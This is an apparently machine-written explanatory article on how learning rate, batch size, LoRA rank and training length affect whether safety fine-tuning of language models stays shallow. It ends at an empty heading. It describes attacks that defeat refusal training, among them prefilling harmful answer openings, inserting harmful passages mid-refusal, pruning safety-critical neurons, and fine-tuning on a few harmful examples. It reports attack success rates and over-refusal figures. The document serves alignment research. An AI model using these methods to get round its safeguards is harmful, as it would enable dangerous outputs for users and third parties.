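# How learning rate, batch size, LoRA rank and training length affect whether safety fine-tuning stays shallow or generalizes

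## What is safety fine-tuning, and what do the optimizer's settings control?

Safety fine-tuning trains a language model to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. Developers take a model that already writes fluent text and train it further on a comparatively small set of examples, such as a request for bomb-making instructions followed by a refusal. The same examples can produce different results depending on the settings of the optimizer, the algorithm that changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output). The settings control how far the weights move at each update, how many examples feed into an update, how many updates to make, and whether to train all the weights or only a small add-on. Refusal often fails on unfamiliar requests, or disappears after further training on harmless data. How much of that weakness the settings explain is an open question.

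### What the training minimizes

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Each example pairs a harmful request x with a refusal y, and training raises the probability that the model gives to that refusal. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of the whole refusal is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the request and on the tokens before it. The negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, which is the loss:

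L = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

A token that the model already gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to this sum, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6, so unlikely tokens dominate. The sum includes every position in the answer, but in practice training changes the model's predictions far more at some positions than at others. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) uses this method instead of reinforcement learning because it is simpler, takes less compute and needs no separate reward model.

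Preference optimization works with pairs of answers instead. In the most common version, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced under the abbreviation DPO, each request comes with a preferred answer (here the refusal) and a rejected one (here the harmful answer). Training widens the gap between their log-probabilities, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model, and pairs that the model ranks wrongly get more weight. Written out, with σ for the logistic function and β for a constant that controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy, the loss for one pair is:

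L = − log σ( β · [log-ratio of the preferred answer − log-ratio of the rejected answer] )

where each log-ratio compares the trained model's probability for an answer with the frozen copy's.

### From a loss to a change in the weights

To lower either loss, the training code computes a gradient g, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The plainest rule then moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction:

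w ← w − ηg

Each such update is called a step, and η is the learning rate. A schedule usually multiplies η by a factor that changes during training. The factor typically rises from near zero over the first few steps (the warm-up), then falls linearly or along a cosine curve.

The gradient in each step is an average over a batch of examples. When a batch does not fit in memory, the code can use gradient accumulation, which processes the batch in smaller pieces, adds up their gradients and updates the weights once at the end. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of over-refusal, trains its models to refuse with pieces of 4 examples and 32 accumulations, for an effective batch size of 128. Using several devices in parallel multiplies the effective batch size again. The batch size reported in a paper can be ambiguous. *LoX* (2025), which proposes a way of protecting safety training,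 lists "a batch size of 16, a gradient accumulation step of 4" for one of its runs, which could mean an effective batch size of 16 or 64.

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The number of steps in a run is therefore the number of examples divided by the effective batch size, times the number of epochs.

Most recipes for fine-tuning language models replace the plain rule with AdamW. Its core is Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed so that each weight gets its own step size. For every weight the optimizer keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, corrects both for having started at zero, and applies:

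w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying all gradients by ten changes nothing here, because the factor cancels. What counts is consistency. If a weight's gradient keeps roughly the same sign and size, the fraction is close to 1 and the weight moves by about η. If the gradient flips from batch to batch, the fraction is close to zero and the weight hardly moves. The W stands for weight decay, a slight pull of all weights toward zero, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, separated from the gradient term so that Adam's rescaling would not distort it.

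### How far can a weight travel?

An Adam step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate η at most, so the number of steps times η gives a rough ceiling on how far any one weight can move during a run. With 10,000 training examples, one epoch takes 625 steps at an effective batch size of 16, and 79 steps at 128, including a final partial batch of 16 examples.

| Effective batch size | Learning rate | Epochs | Steps | Ceiling (steps × learning rate) |
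|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.00002 | 1 | 625 | 0.0125 |
| 128 | 0.00002 | 1 | 79 | 0.0016 |
| 128 | 0.00002 | 8 | 632 | 0.0126 |
| 128 | 0.00016 | 1 | 79 | 0.0126 |

With a fixed dataset, changing the batch size always changes something else too. Between the top two rows, the batch size rises eightfold and the number of updates falls to an eighth, so either change could explain a difference between the resulting models. Training for eight epochs restores the number of updates but trains the model on every example eight times. Raising the learning rate eightfold instead restores the ceiling, but with fewer, larger updates.

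The ceiling is only a guide. Decaying the learning rate linearly to zero halves it, and it doesn't include changes from weight decay. Kingma and Ba also give a looser bound for a weight whose gradient was zero at every earlier step, which is about 3.2 times the learning rate with their default constants, but such cases are rare. Actual movement usually stays well below the ceiling because gradients partly cancel. They cancel less when each one averages over more examples, so it is likely that a step at batch size 128 comes closer to its ceiling than a step at 16 and that the eightfold gap in the table overstates the difference in actual movement.

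In *Beware of the Batch Size*, Lee and Lee (2026) measured how much batch size matters when fine-tuning for mathematics rather than safety. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, for one epoch on 100,000 mathematics examples. Even with the best learning rate found separately for each batch size, changing the batch size shifted accuracy by more than 10%. When they instead fixed the number of steps at 200, larger batches, which also saw more data, did better up to a point, after which the gains stopped. Part of the apparent harm from large batches in the one-epoch runs therefore came from too few updates. Removing the learning-rate warm-up made little difference, but removing the cosine decay lowered accuracy by about 5%.

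### LoRA: rank also changes the size of the update

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. The cheaper and very common alternative is low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed as a way to leave each original weight matrix W frozen and train only a small addition to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

B is a tall matrix with r columns, and A is a wide one with r rows. The rank r caps the number of independent directions in which W can change. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A together have 65,536 at rank 8. Training normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the model is unchanged at first. The constant α scales the product BA.

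Changing the rank changes the adapter's capacity, and it can also change the size of the update. Each entry of BA is a sum of r products. If the entries of B are at most b in magnitude and those of A at most a, each entry of the scaled update is at most (α/r) · r · ab, which is αab. Raising the rank from 8 to 64 leaves this limit unchanged if α stays at 32, but raises it eightfold under the other common practice of setting α to twice the rank. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) reports that both practices are in use, and also describes a proposal to divide α by the square root of the rank.

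*Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) derives how the best learning rate changes with rank. Under the usual starting values, if the factor in front of BA stays constant as the rank grows (as it does with α equal to r or 2r), the best learning rate falls with the square root of the rank, so quadrupling the rank halves it. If the factor shrinks in proportion to 1/r (as it does with α fixed), the best rate hardly depends on rank. The rule is different when A starts with zeros and B with random numbers. The theory assumes very large matrices and a simplified Adam, but sweeps on a Llama model with a billion weights followed the same pattern, and the best learning rate differed by more than a factor of ten between two of these standard configurations. An experiment that raises the rank but keeps the learning rate fixed may therefore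 partly measure the effect of larger updates.

Researchers disagree about whether α is simply a second learning rate. Hu and colleagues considered the two roughly interchangeable under Adam and did not tune α. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) argues that they have different effects. When a step changes both A and B, the change in their product BA has two terms that each include the change to only one matrix, and a third that multiplies the two changes together. The first two terms grow with αη, where η is the learning rate. The third grows with αη² and may not point in a useful direction. Raising the learning rate therefore increases the third term's share of the change, while raising α does not. In sweeps on general instruction data, which did not measure refusal, a larger α reached a lower loss than any increase in the learning rate could.

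The learning rate alone does not give the size of the update in a published safety recipe, because the update is also scaled by α/r, the factor in front of BA. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* uses a learning rate of 0.0001 with r = 8 and α = 32, so its factor is 4. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), which also fine-tunes models on refusals, uses 0.00001 and α = 16, which would give a factor of 2 at the same rank. The learning rates differ tenfold, but at equal rank the products of rate and factor would differ twentyfold.

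### How researchers score safety

To see whether a setting helped, researchers send the trained model a list of harmful prompts and count the unsafe answers. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of prompts that receive one:

ASR = (number of answers that the scorer labels unsafe) / (number of harmful prompts)

Lower is safer. Despite the name, the prompts need not contain any trick; plain harmful requests count too.

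The simplest way to score answers is to search them for refusal phrases. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as safe if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "I cannot" and "unethical", but also "Hello!". Other researchers use a classifier, a separate model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, and often choose Meta's Llama Guard. A third method is to give a general-purpose model a written policy and ask it to judge the answers. Kim and colleagues also do this, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate each answer from 1 to 5 and counting only a 5 as unsafe. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on testing models with harmful prompts and found that 39 used classifiers, 35 used judges and 14 used phrase lists, often in combination. The same answers can get a different attack success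 rate (ASR) from each method.

The difference is partly one of definition. An answer can be harmless without refusing anything, for example by explaining why a plan is dangerous without helping anyone carry it out. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) therefore score refusal and harmfulness separately, with a different evaluator for each.

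A model can get a low ASR by refusing everything, so ASR should be reported alongside over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 such harmless requests, including "Where can I buy a can of coke?", and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. With its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the harmless requests and partly refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, those figures fell to 14% and 15.6%, although the weights were the same. Comparisons of over-refusal across training settings therefore have to use the same system prompt.

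### Two stages that pull in different directions

Everything so far also applies to later fine-tuning, meaning any further training of a model that has already been through safety training. The data are usually harmless, such as a company's support tickets or school mathematics. The optimizer is the same, and the loss is generally the same sum over answer tokens, so only the examples and the starting point differ. Papers sometimes use the same term for both stages. Kim and colleagues, for example, use "the safety fine-tuning problem" to mean learning a new task without losing the old refusals, which is later fine-tuning.

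A setting can have opposite effects depending on the model's starting point. A model entering safety fine-tuning still complies with many harmful requests, and its weights have to move some distance before it refuses them. If the learning rate is very low or the steps are few, it may not learn to refuse. A model entering later fine-tuning already refuses, and the less its weights move, the more of that behaviour is likely to survive. So a lower learning rate could weaken safety in the first stage but protect it in the second. The two stages can also use very different settings within one paper. *LoX* trains Llama-2-7B for safety with DPO at a learning rate of 0.000005 and a batch size of 128, then fine-tunes the result on school mathematics at ten times that rate and a batch size of 20.

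The evidence for this argument is stronger for later fine-tuning than for safety fine-tuning. Direct tests exist for later fine-tuning, and Kim and colleagues cut the attack success rate from about 16% to under 5% by changing only these settings. For safety fine-tuning, *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* offers little beyond an informal observation that too low a learning rate made LoRA training slow to converge, while too high a rate in full fine-tuning made the model forget earlier knowledge. Larger updates can therefore do damage during safety fine-tuning as well, which complicates the argument.

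## What does it mean for safety training to be shallow?

Researchers call safety training shallow when it mainly changes how a model's answers begin. This definition comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Other researchers have since used the word for different weaknesses, such as refusals that disappear after later fine-tuning. A model can have one of these weaknesses without the others, so it matters which one an experiment measures.

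### A refusal phrase is almost enough

Safety-trained models tend to refuse in the same few words. Qi and colleagues tested two of them on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the safety-trained version of Llama-2-7B, began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Google's Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable". In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern on 50 requests from another test set, AdvBench. Every refusal by the Llama model started with "I", and 96% started with "I cannot fulfill".

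These phrases could be a mere by-product of refusing. To find out, Qi and colleagues turned to the base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no safety training. They used prefilling, which means fixing the first tokens of an answer and letting the model continue. With a refusal phrase as the fixed opening, the base models produced far fewer answers that GPT-4, acting as judge, rated harmful:

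| Fixed opening | Llama-2-7B base, harmful answers | Gemma-7B base, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With no fixed opening, the safety-trained versions gave harmful answers 0% (Llama) and 2.1% (Gemma) of the time. The base Gemma model did slightly better than its safety-trained version when its answers began with the longest phrase. With "I apologize" alone, the match was much less close, and about one answer in seven was still harmful.

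This is likely because text that opens with a refusal rarely goes on to comply, and a base model has already learned this pattern from ordinary writing. Safety training can therefore reach a good score just by making a refusal phrase likely at the start of a response, without changing the model's other predictions.

### Measuring the change token by token

The prefilling experiment shows that the shortcut exists, but not that real safety training takes it. For that, Qi and colleagues compared each safety-trained (or "aligned") model with its base model at every position in an answer. Their measure is the per-token KL divergence. For a request x and a fixed answer y, its value at position k is:

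D(k) = Σᵥ P_aligned(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) · log [ P_aligned(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) / P_base(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) ]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and D(k) is zero if the two models make identical predictions. Suppose for simplicity that only two tokens are possible at each position, and that at the first position one opens a refusal and the other opens a compliant answer. If the aligned model gives the refusal token a probability of 0.99 and the base model gives it 0.30, the divergence is about 1.14. If at a later position the aligned model gives one token a probability of 0.40 and the base model gives it 0.38, the divergence is about 0.001.

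To test whether the aligned model still differs from the base model once an answer is already harmful, Qi and colleagues used answers that were harmful from beginning to end. They generated these answers to the HEx-PHI instructions with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safeguards had been removed. For both the Llama and the Gemma pair, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. After reading a few tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned model predicted the next token much as its base model did.

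An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first token. The later tokens then remain as likely as before once the first is in place. Prefilling tests for this by starting the model's response with harmful text. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never gave harmful answers without prefilling, but its attack success rate (ASR) was 42.1% after five prefilled tokens of a harmful answer, 51.5% after ten and 57.0% after forty.

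The KL measurement captures every difference between the two models, including those unrelated to safety. Llama-2-7B-Chat has also learned to hold a conversation, which probably explains some of the early divergence. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), which found the same decline in Llama 3 models, partly supports this. The tokens to which the base model still gave higher probability than the aligned model did included many harmless ones related to style and structure. The paper also compared the base model of Llama 3.1 with the aligned model of Llama 3, so part of the difference may have nothing to do with safety training.

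### Do newer models have the same weakness?

The original measurements covered small models that are now old. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) repeated the prefilling test on a wider range of models, with harmful openings of up to thousands of tokens. On AdvBench, a 25-token opening cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10%, even for recent models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. The test searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases, so an answer that turned harmless without refusing would count as a failure. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (January 2026) evaluated 32 open models and 8 commercial ones, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and still listed user-defined answer openings as a risk for commercial services.

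Zhang and colleagues also inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer, and read the model's hidden state (its internal numbers) there. A simple linear classifier used these numbers to distinguish harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy, and it kept working after 2,500 tokens of harmful text. The hidden state therefore still contained the information that the answer was harmful long after the model had stopped refusing.

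This can't all be credited to safety training, because the classifier worked almost as well on a DeepSeek model that rarely refused even with the marker inserted. A model may represent harm simply as part of representing the text's meaning. The influence of that information on the next token is what seems to fade with depth.

### A harmful passage in the middle of a refusal

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that a model is often still unsafe after a long and proper refusal. A short harmful passage placed inside the refusal can redirect the model into producing harmful content. The problem is therefore not only that protection is limited to the start of an answer.

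They explain this by saying that language models tend to continue in whatever direction the text has taken. They took 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and recorded how much probability two base Llama models gave to each actual next token. The average rose sharply after the first few positions and then leveled off, for both refusals and harmful answers. Lyu and colleagues also use this tendency to explain, through the gradients, why training changes the first tokens most. If this tendency keeps a harmful answer going, the harmful text that starts it could appear anywhere in the answer. *Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety* reports a similar result for short insertions at any point in an answer, and treats the weakness at the first tokens as a special case. It also finds that how closely a model's hidden state matches an internal "refusal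 direction" does not predict whether the model withstands such an insertion, which is another sign that internal representations and behavior do not always match.

Token depth is therefore an incomplete measure. A KL curve gives one number per position along one kind of text, usually an answer that is harmful throughout. A model could score well at position 50 of such an answer and still behave like its base model when a harmful sentence follows 50 tokens of refusal, even though the position is similar. A fuller measure would be how likely the model is to return to a refusal after harmful text, wherever that text occurs. The practical danger is narrower than it may seem, because an attacker needs some control over how the model's answer is generated to place text inside it. Anyone running an open-weight model has that control, but someone who can only send messages to a chatbot usually does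 not.

### Training can spread the change over more tokens

The concentration at the first tokens is avoidable. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then a reply. The training conversations had several turns, and half built up to a harmful request. In the simpler of two versions, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for writing the correct decision in the final turn.

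Ma and colleagues then measured the per-token KL divergence between the model after this training and the model before it, with the same instructions in the prompt. The divergence was spread over the positions where the model normally writes its assessment, peaked around the decision and faded afterwards. It was not highest at the first few tokens, so the pattern that Qi and colleagues found depends on how a model is trained.

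The new curve is not directly comparable with the old one. Both of Ma and colleagues' starting models had already been through safety training, so their curve shows what the extra training changed, while Qi and colleagues measured the whole distance from a base model. Ma and colleagues also scored the models on a direct reply by the original model, with no assessment or decision in it. The peak therefore lies where the decision would usually fall, which is weaker evidence than a peak at an actual decision.

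More direct evidence comes from experiments that overwrote the model's decision on 104 harmful final turns held out from training. Forcing the word "refuse" made even the untrained models completely safe, much as a refusal phrase had done for the base models in the earlier work. Forcing "comply" made the untrained models unsafe, but the trained ones stayed far safer, so the training had changed more than the choice of label. When a forced refusal was followed by a growing stretch of harmful text, the trained Llama model lost its protection gradually, while the trained Qwen3 model did only a little better than its untrained version. Evidently, a change can reach later tokens without making a model much more resistant to prefilling. The training also raised the Llama model's over-refusal on XSTest from 10.0% to 20.4%.

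In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found an even longer-lasting change in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They first fine-tuned the models on examples that assess a harmful request and then refuse it. They then used reinforcement learning with separate rewards for safe reasoning, harmless content, consistency between reasoning and answer, and usefulness. Divergence from the original model stayed high throughout the reasoning and the answer on safety data, but stayed very low on general data. Some of the divergence on safety data may come from learning to write assessments, which does not necessarily make every later token safer.

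Neither study tests the optimizer's settings separately. Both changed the answer format, the training data and the objective together, so they show that training can move its effect to later tokens, but not that a different learning rate or more steps would do so.

### Refusal as a yes-or-no decision

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, use "superficial", a word close to "shallow", for a different claim. They observe that a model able to carry out a harmful request must already have the knowledge to do so, which leaves safety training little to teach. They hypothesize that it teaches the model an implicit binary classification, whether to fulfill or refuse a request, and gives it a small set of refusal phrases.

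To test this, Li and Kim compared hidden states in Llama models with and without safety training. They gave each model a harmful request alone, then the same request followed by the start of either a refusal or a compliant answer. In the safety-trained models, the hidden state for the bare request was closer to the refusal version. In the models without safety training, it was closer to the compliant version. The hypothesis predicts this result, but Li and Kim acknowledge that the result doesn't prove the hypothesis, since safety training may also make subtler changes.

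They also removed parts of the network to see which parts refusal depends on. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, removing the 1.3% of units (neurons and channels) that mattered most for safety relative to general ability raised the average ASR from 10% to 66%, while average accuracy on general tasks fell only from 58.3% to 56.9%. Removing the 14.8% of units that seemed redundant raised the ASR to only 14.6%. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, removing the 1.4% of units that mattered most for safety raised the ASR from 15.5% to 86.5%.

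These figures show that refusal fails without a small set of units, but not that those units are sufficient for refusal or that training changed nothing else. Li and Kim counted about 70% of the units in Llama-2-7B-Chat as contributing to both safety and general ability.

Li and Kim's hypothesis concerns what the model learns and how much of the network it needs, whereas Qi and colleagues' claim concerns where in the answer the effect appears. A model that made the same simple decision again before every token would be superficial in Li and Kim's sense, but the effect would extend through the whole answer. Li and Kim recommend repeating the decision in this way because they believe current training maintains it for only a limited number of tokens. Their follow-up, *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* (Li and Kim, 2025), traces the weakness to the assumption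 that models will learn the decision implicitly. The written decision in *ShallowDefend* is one way to make it explicit.

### Four meanings of "shallow"

Papers often use "shallow" to mean several things at once. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), for example, calls safety training shallow because it acts on the first few tokens, relies on few neurons, can depend on a single internal direction and fails after fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples. Separating these four meanings helps when studying the optimizer's settings, because a setting could affect one without affecting the others.

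| Meaning | How to measure it | Result that counts as shallow |
|---|---|---|
| Small token depth | Per-token KL divergence, and ASR after prefilling | The divergence falls, or ASR rises, within a few tokens |
| Small or low-rank weight change | Size and singular values of the difference between aligned and base weights | The difference is small, or a few directions account for most of it |
| Failure on new kinds of request | ASR on topics, wordings or formats absent from training | ASR is much higher than on familiar requests |
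| Low persistence | ASR before and after a fixed run of later fine-tuning | ASR rises sharply |

The weight change, ΔW, is each aligned weight matrix minus its base version. Its overall size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, usually divided by the same quantity for the base matrix. Its singular values give the strength of the change along each independent direction. If the squares of the three largest make up 90% of the sum of all the squared singular values, the change is close to rank 3. Low rank and small size are separate properties, because a change along one direction can still be large. Li and Kim's removal experiments instead measure which units the finished model depends on.

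A model can fail on new kinds of request even when training has altered many tokens. In the simpler version of *ShallowDefend*, the trained Llama model answered safely in 98.8% of test conversations that used the same kinds of attack as its training data, but in only 58.5% of conversations written by human attackers. Something unrelated to the harm, such as the requested style of answer, may also cause failures. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) found in *When Style Breaks Safety* that fine-tuning models on one style, such as lists, made them more vulnerable to harmful requests that ask for that style.

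How well safety training persists depends on the later training a researcher chooses to test it with. In one of Qi and colleagues' experiments, six training steps on harmful examples raised the attack success rate against Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%. A short training run on school mathematics is a much milder test.

Safety training can be deep in one sense and shallow in another. Suppose a developer trains model A with a rank-4 LoRA adapter on recovery examples about weapons, in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns to a refusal. After 100 tokens of a harmful answer about weapons, model A returns to a refusal 95% of the time, yet it complies with 60% of requests for help with fraud. Its training is deep in tokens but shallow in weight change and in coverage of requests. Suppose model B instead gets full fine-tuning on ordinary refusals across hundreds of topics. Its weight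 change is large and spread over many directions, and it refuses 98% of unfamiliar requests, but it complies half the time when its answer begins with five tokens of compliance. Model B would do better than model A on a test of new topics but worse on a prefilling test. Neither test measures which model would keep more of its refusals after a month of fine-tuning on customer-service transcripts.

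## Why does training change mainly the first tokens, and could larger or longer updates reach further?

A base model can already continue a refusal, so safety training mainly has to teach it to start one. Lyu and colleagues formalize this observation, and their main theorem includes both the learning rate and the number of steps. It is one of the few results that link optimizer settings to token depth, but it proves less than it may seem to.

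### Predictable tokens produce small gradients

A language model picks its next token in two stages. It gives every token v in its vocabulary a score z_v, called a logit, and then the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p_v = exp(z_v) / Σᵤ exp(z_u)

The training loss at each position is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct token. Its gradient with respect to the logits is p − 1 for the correct token and p_v for every other token v. The length of this gradient lies between 1 − p and √2 · (1 − p), depending on how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens.

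| Probability of the correct token | Loss | Length of the gradient at the logits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 to 1.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 to 0.71 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 to 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.010 to 0.014 |

Suppose a base model starts its answer to a harmful request with "I" with a probability of 0.01, but gives "request" a probability of 0.99 after "I cannot fulfill your". During fine-tuning on this refusal, the opening token has about a hundred times as much effect on the logits as the later one.

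Measurements in real models show the same pattern. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) found that during reinforcement learning, the size of a token's gradient over all of the model's weights was roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. For preference optimization, *ConfPO* (2025) reports that high-confidence tokens had smaller gradients throughout training, and that training on only the low-confidence tokens worked better than training on all tokens.

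Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama-2-7B-Chat by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful answers, and measured the loss and gradient at each token position. Both were much larger at the first few tokens, where the model still gave most of its probability to a refusal. Loss and gradient were probably also largest there during the original safety training, which pushed the model toward refusal, but they did not measure this.

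### The bound on later positions

Lyu and colleagues assume that for any ε > 0, there is a position t_c after which the base model gives every actual next token a probability above 1 − ε, in harmful answers as well as refusals. They call this assumption autoregressive consistency.

The next step is to ask how much the probabilities at such a position can respond to a change in the logits. The matrix A of these responses is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is now the whole list of probabilities. All its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1, so the sum of its squared entries is at most the sum of its diagonal entries:

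‖A‖² ≤ 1 − Σᵥ p_v² ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)² < 2ε

The logits themselves depend on the weights θ. If C is an upper limit on the strength of that dependence, the chain rule gives a limit for the probabilities, and dividing by p gives one for the loss:

‖∇p‖ < C√(2ε)  and  ‖∇ log p‖ < C√(2ε) / (1 − ε)

At ε = 0.01, the factor multiplying C in the second limit is 0.14, ten times the largest value in the table for a probability of 0.99. The limit is therefore loose, and the real gradient falls faster than the limit does.

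This result means that late refusal tokens have little influence on the weights, and that late predictions change little when training on other tokens updates the weights. The second effect is the one that matters for prefilling, because ordinary supervised training on refusals contains no harmful openings. It can change what the model predicts inside a harmful answer only as a side effect, which is small where the harmful continuation is nearly certain.

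DPO trains on harmful answers directly, but the same limit applies to their late tokens. DPO also multiplies the gradient of each pair of answers by a weight shared by all their tokens, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens. Suppose training raises the probability of the refusal's first token from 0.01 to 0.99 and lowers that of the harmful answer's first token from 0.9 to 0.01. With β = 0.1, these two changes alone cut the weight to about 0.29. Every later token in the pair then has less influence on the update, even though its own probability has not changed.

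### From one step to a whole training run

So far the argument covers only the first update. Later updates could in principle make the model's predictions at late positions less certain, which would let the gradients there grow. Lyu and colleagues' theorem limits how fast that can happen under plain gradient descent.

Let ε₀ be the initial uncertainty at late positions, so that the base model gives each late token a probability above 1 − ε₀. Let εₖ be the corresponding figure after k steps, and let sₖ = η‖∇L‖ be the length of the next step, where η is the learning rate. The proof then defines:

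εₖ₊₁ = εₖ + C√(2εₖ) · sₖ + (B/2) · sₖ²

The middle term comes from the limit on ∇p. The last term allows for curvature, with B as an upper limit on the second derivative of the probabilities. To simplify, let α be the larger of C/√2 and √(B/2). Then C√2 is at most 2α, and B/2 is at most α², so the right-hand side is no larger than a perfect square:

εₖ₊₁ ≤ εₖ + 2α√εₖ · sₖ + α²sₖ² = (√εₖ + αsₖ)²

Taking square roots shows that √ε grows by at most αsₖ per step. If the gradient's length never exceeds G, each step is at most ηG long, and after K steps:

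√ε_K ≤ √ε₀ + αηKG

The total change in the predictions at any late position is at most ε_K − ε₀. To keep this below a chosen tolerance ε₂, it is enough that (√ε₀ + αηKG)² ≤ ε₀ + ε₂, which rearranges to:

αηKG ≤ √(ε₀ + ε₂) − √ε₀

This is the theorem's condition on the learning rate, with αKG moved to the other side. For ε₀ = 0.01 and ε₂ = 0.1, the right-hand side is √0.11 − √0.01, about 0.23. As long as αηKG stays below 0.23, the next-token distribution at every late position stays within a distance of 0.1 from the base model's.

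The learning rate and the number of steps enter only as a product, so 100 steps at 0.00002 count the same as 200 steps at 0.00001. Batch size and LoRA rank do not appear, although they could affect the constants.

### How much does the theorem prove?

The condition is sufficient for shallowness but not necessary, so above 0.23 late predictions may change a lot or hardly at all. The theorem also doesn't show that a large change would make the model safer. A learning rate high enough to break the condition could just as well make late tokens incoherent, so the theorem is not a reason to train harder.

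Nobody has measured α and G for a real model, but a rough estimate suggests that the condition is very strict. The proof's limit on late predictions depends only on the length of each step, so it also holds for Adam with the actual step lengths in place of ηG. Llama-2-7B has about 6.7 billion weights. In full fine-tuning, Adam's first step at the full learning rate moves nearly every weight by η, which at 0.00002 gives a step of length 0.00002 × √6,700,000,000, or about 1.6. C covers the model's 32,000 logits, each with its own row of output weights, so it is at least √32,000, or about 179, provided the final hidden state has a length of at least 1. α is then at least 126, which limits the total path to at most 0.0018, so a single step is already hundreds of times too long.

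Real models still stay shallow after far more than one step, so the guarantee cannot explain most of the shallowness. The main reason is probably that real updates seldom point in the direction that would change late predictions the most. Lyu and colleagues trained their models with AdamW at this same learning rate, so their experiments do not test the theorem in the setting it describes.

The assumption of near-certainty is also too strong. In Lyu and colleagues' measurements, the probability of the next token leveled off at an average of only about 0.5. They argue that this is high for open-ended text, where many phrasings mean the same thing, and say the result supports a "soft" version of the assumption. But with ε₀ = 0.5, the right-hand side of the condition falls from 0.23 to 0.07. The table above also shows that a token with probability 0.5 still has about half the gradient of a token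 with probability 0.01.

In a long response, the later tokens can together contribute more to the gradient than the first few, even if each one contributes less. Qi and colleagues quote a 325-token refusal by Llama-2-7B-Chat. If the first five tokens each had a gradient of length 1 and the other 320 each had a gradient of length 0.5, the later gradients would add up to 32 times as much as the first five, provided they all pointed the same way.

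The gradients from late tokens probably do not all point the same way. Where a model is uncertain because several phrasings are equally good, raising the probability of one lowers the others. If the training refusals use each phrasing about as often as the base model would, these gradients cancel on average, and the late tokens cause little lasting change even when the model gives them a probability of only 0.5. This requires only that the training refusals continue much as the base model would have continued them, which is more plausible than the model being nearly certain of every late token. It also suggests that batch size matters, since the gradients cancel less completely in a small batch and leave more noise in the update.

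Training changes the first token most because nearly all refusals start with the same one. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) analyzes this with the stable rank, a measure of how many directions a set of vectors effectively spans. When every refusal in the training data starts with the same token, the stable rank of the first-token targets is 1, its minimum, and the resulting gradients tend to reinforce one another. Varying the openings in equal proportions raises the stable rank. Adam may strengthen the effect, because its steps are largest when gradients are consistent.

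### Does a late position weaken learning by itself?

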